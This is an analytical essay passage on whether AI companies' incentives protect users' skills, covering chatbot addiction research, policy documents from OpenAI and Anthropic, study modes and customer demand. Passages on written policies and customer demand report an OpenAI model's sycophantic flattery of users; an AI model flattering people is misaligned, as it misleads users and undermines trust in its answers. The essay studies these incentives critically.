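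By contrast, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, treat addiction as real and distinguish three types: compulsive role-play, companionship and question-asking. According to *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, UBC, some people's daily lives have suffered and chatbot design could be partly to blame. The researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted or feared they might be, so the study documents these experiences but cannot show how common they are. In the third type, "epistemic rabbit holes", people cannot stop asking questions, which is nearly the opposite of handing over a task and moving on.

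*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful review on skill because it sorts its 37 studies by whether researchers measured compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance or emotional dependence. In the studies of cognitive over-reliance, it found converging evidence that people's skills erode and that their performance declines when AI is unavailable.

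The studies behind that finding are weak evidence for claim 3. Almost all 37 relied on surveys, most measured participants only once, and more than half sampled only college or university students. Dagnino and colleagues did not rate the studies' quality; reviews meant to map a field usually don't. A survey can show that people who rely on AI feel less able, but people who are less able may be more likely to rely on it. The randomised fraction trials are better evidence, although they lasted only minutes.

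In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of what people understand by AI dependence, young adults associated dependence with lost confidence and a feeling that their abilities were wasting away. Claim 3 therefore needs a qualification, because users sometimes notice the loss. However, these participants described a general pattern, and a person who feels that AI has made her a worse writer still has no particular reply to rate poorly.

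### Written policies

Companies have stated aims that could offset the pressure towards finished answers. In an August 2025 post on what it is optimising ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason.

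If OpenAI follows this policy, it has little reason to pad conversations, which a reward for session length would encourage. But the policy may do nothing to protect users' skills. The woman with the fraction problem wanted the answer, 49/120, and got it. By the policy's standard, giving her the finished answer is a complete success, while giving her a hint she did not ask for would be a failure.

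OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out, as OpenAI acknowledged afterwards. The rule did not prevent the behaviour because the company had not tested whether the model followed it. The current rules on reliance deal mainly with emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance that its models should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation. In one of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to act as a mathematics tutor who gives hints, and the model is supposed to keep to this even if the student demands the solution. A school can therefore buy or build a tutor that withholds answers, but the example does not apply to a student using ordinary ChatGPT, where no developer has given that instruction.

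Anthropic comes closer to addressing the argument about skill in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and also uses in training. According to the constitution, Claude should not foster reliance on itself when this is against the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The document's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

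This policy is close to the test that the earlier algebra suggests, and it applies without users having to switch on a mode. But it works only as well as Claude's guess about the user, and the code example suggests that Claude will write the code when in doubt. The policy also has difficulty with users who would, on reflection, endorse their reliance but have misjudged how much they are losing, because it defers to a judgement that the trials found unreliable.

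Tests are needed to show whether these policies change behaviour, and developers report their tests of a new model in its system card, the document that accompanies its release. No measure of dependence on the assistant for skills has become standard in system cards. This omission reflects what a company can measure before release rather than a lack of interest in reliance, since OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its regular tests of new models. A developer can check a model's replies for language that encourages attachment before releasing it, but measuring how well people perform without the model requires people who have already used it for weeks.

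### Learning modes

The companies have also built products for people who want to learn. OpenAI introduced study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google followed in August with Guided Learning in Gemini. Anthropic offers a learning mode for Claude. All three steer the assistant towards questions, hints and worked steps.

Users had to select each of these modes, which limits how much the modes can offset. The students claim 3 describes don't know that being given solutions does them no good, so they have no reason to turn one on. A student who does turn one on can still leave it halfway through a problem or ask for the answer in a new conversation.

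Companies publish little about how much people use these modes, and a count of users would overstate their effect. Some people in the second fraction experiment asked for hints even from an ordinary assistant. If most users of study mode are like them, the mode is serving people who were already looking after their skills. Companies could measure its effect within weeks through an ordinary A/B test, by making the mode the default for randomly chosen users and tracking the change in their requests for solutions.

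OpenAI said at the launch that study mode worked by giving its existing model written instructions, and that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Until a company does so, a learning mode only adds instructions to a model that keeps its trained habits. Such instructions seem to have worked in the Turkish trial but often failed in the tutoring simulations.

The modes show that companies expect some demand for skill-building help. They also give a company an argument for keeping finished answers as the default, because it can tell anyone who objects to use a mode instead.

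### Customers who want the work finished

The strongest commercial force is that most people come to an assistant to get something done. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the largest uses were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). A manager who needs a summary before a meeting has good reason to prefer the summary to advice on summarising.

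Business customers push in the same direction. A firm that pays for a coding assistant judges it by whether the code works, and would cancel if the assistant began asking engineers what they thought the next line should be. The firm has some interest in its engineers' skill, because somebody has to notice when the code is wrong. But it may be able to make up for an engineer's lost skill by hiring someone else or buying a better model, and the engineer would still bear the loss.

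This demand discourages flattery but encourages finished answers. An accountant who wants correct figures gains nothing from hearing that her question was brilliant, so a company that sells to her employer has a reason to remove the praise but no comparable reason to remove the finished spreadsheet. Claim 5 is therefore weaker for flattery, which paying customers, public complaints and new tests all discourage, than for skill loss, because the same customers want the finished answers that the argument warns about.

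It also makes it harder to blame approval signals, as claim 4 does, because a developer who ignored them would still be selling to people who want tasks done. OpenAI kept GG despite its flattery because it was better at mathematics and coding, which shows how much a company can value those abilities.

Schools are the main customers whose interests differ, because a school that pays for a tutor wants pupils who can pass an exam without it. Parents and employers who pay for training may want the same. Their money supports products whose developers have told the model to limit its help, and those products did best in the trials. But it gives a company little reason to change the assistant that the same pupils use at home.
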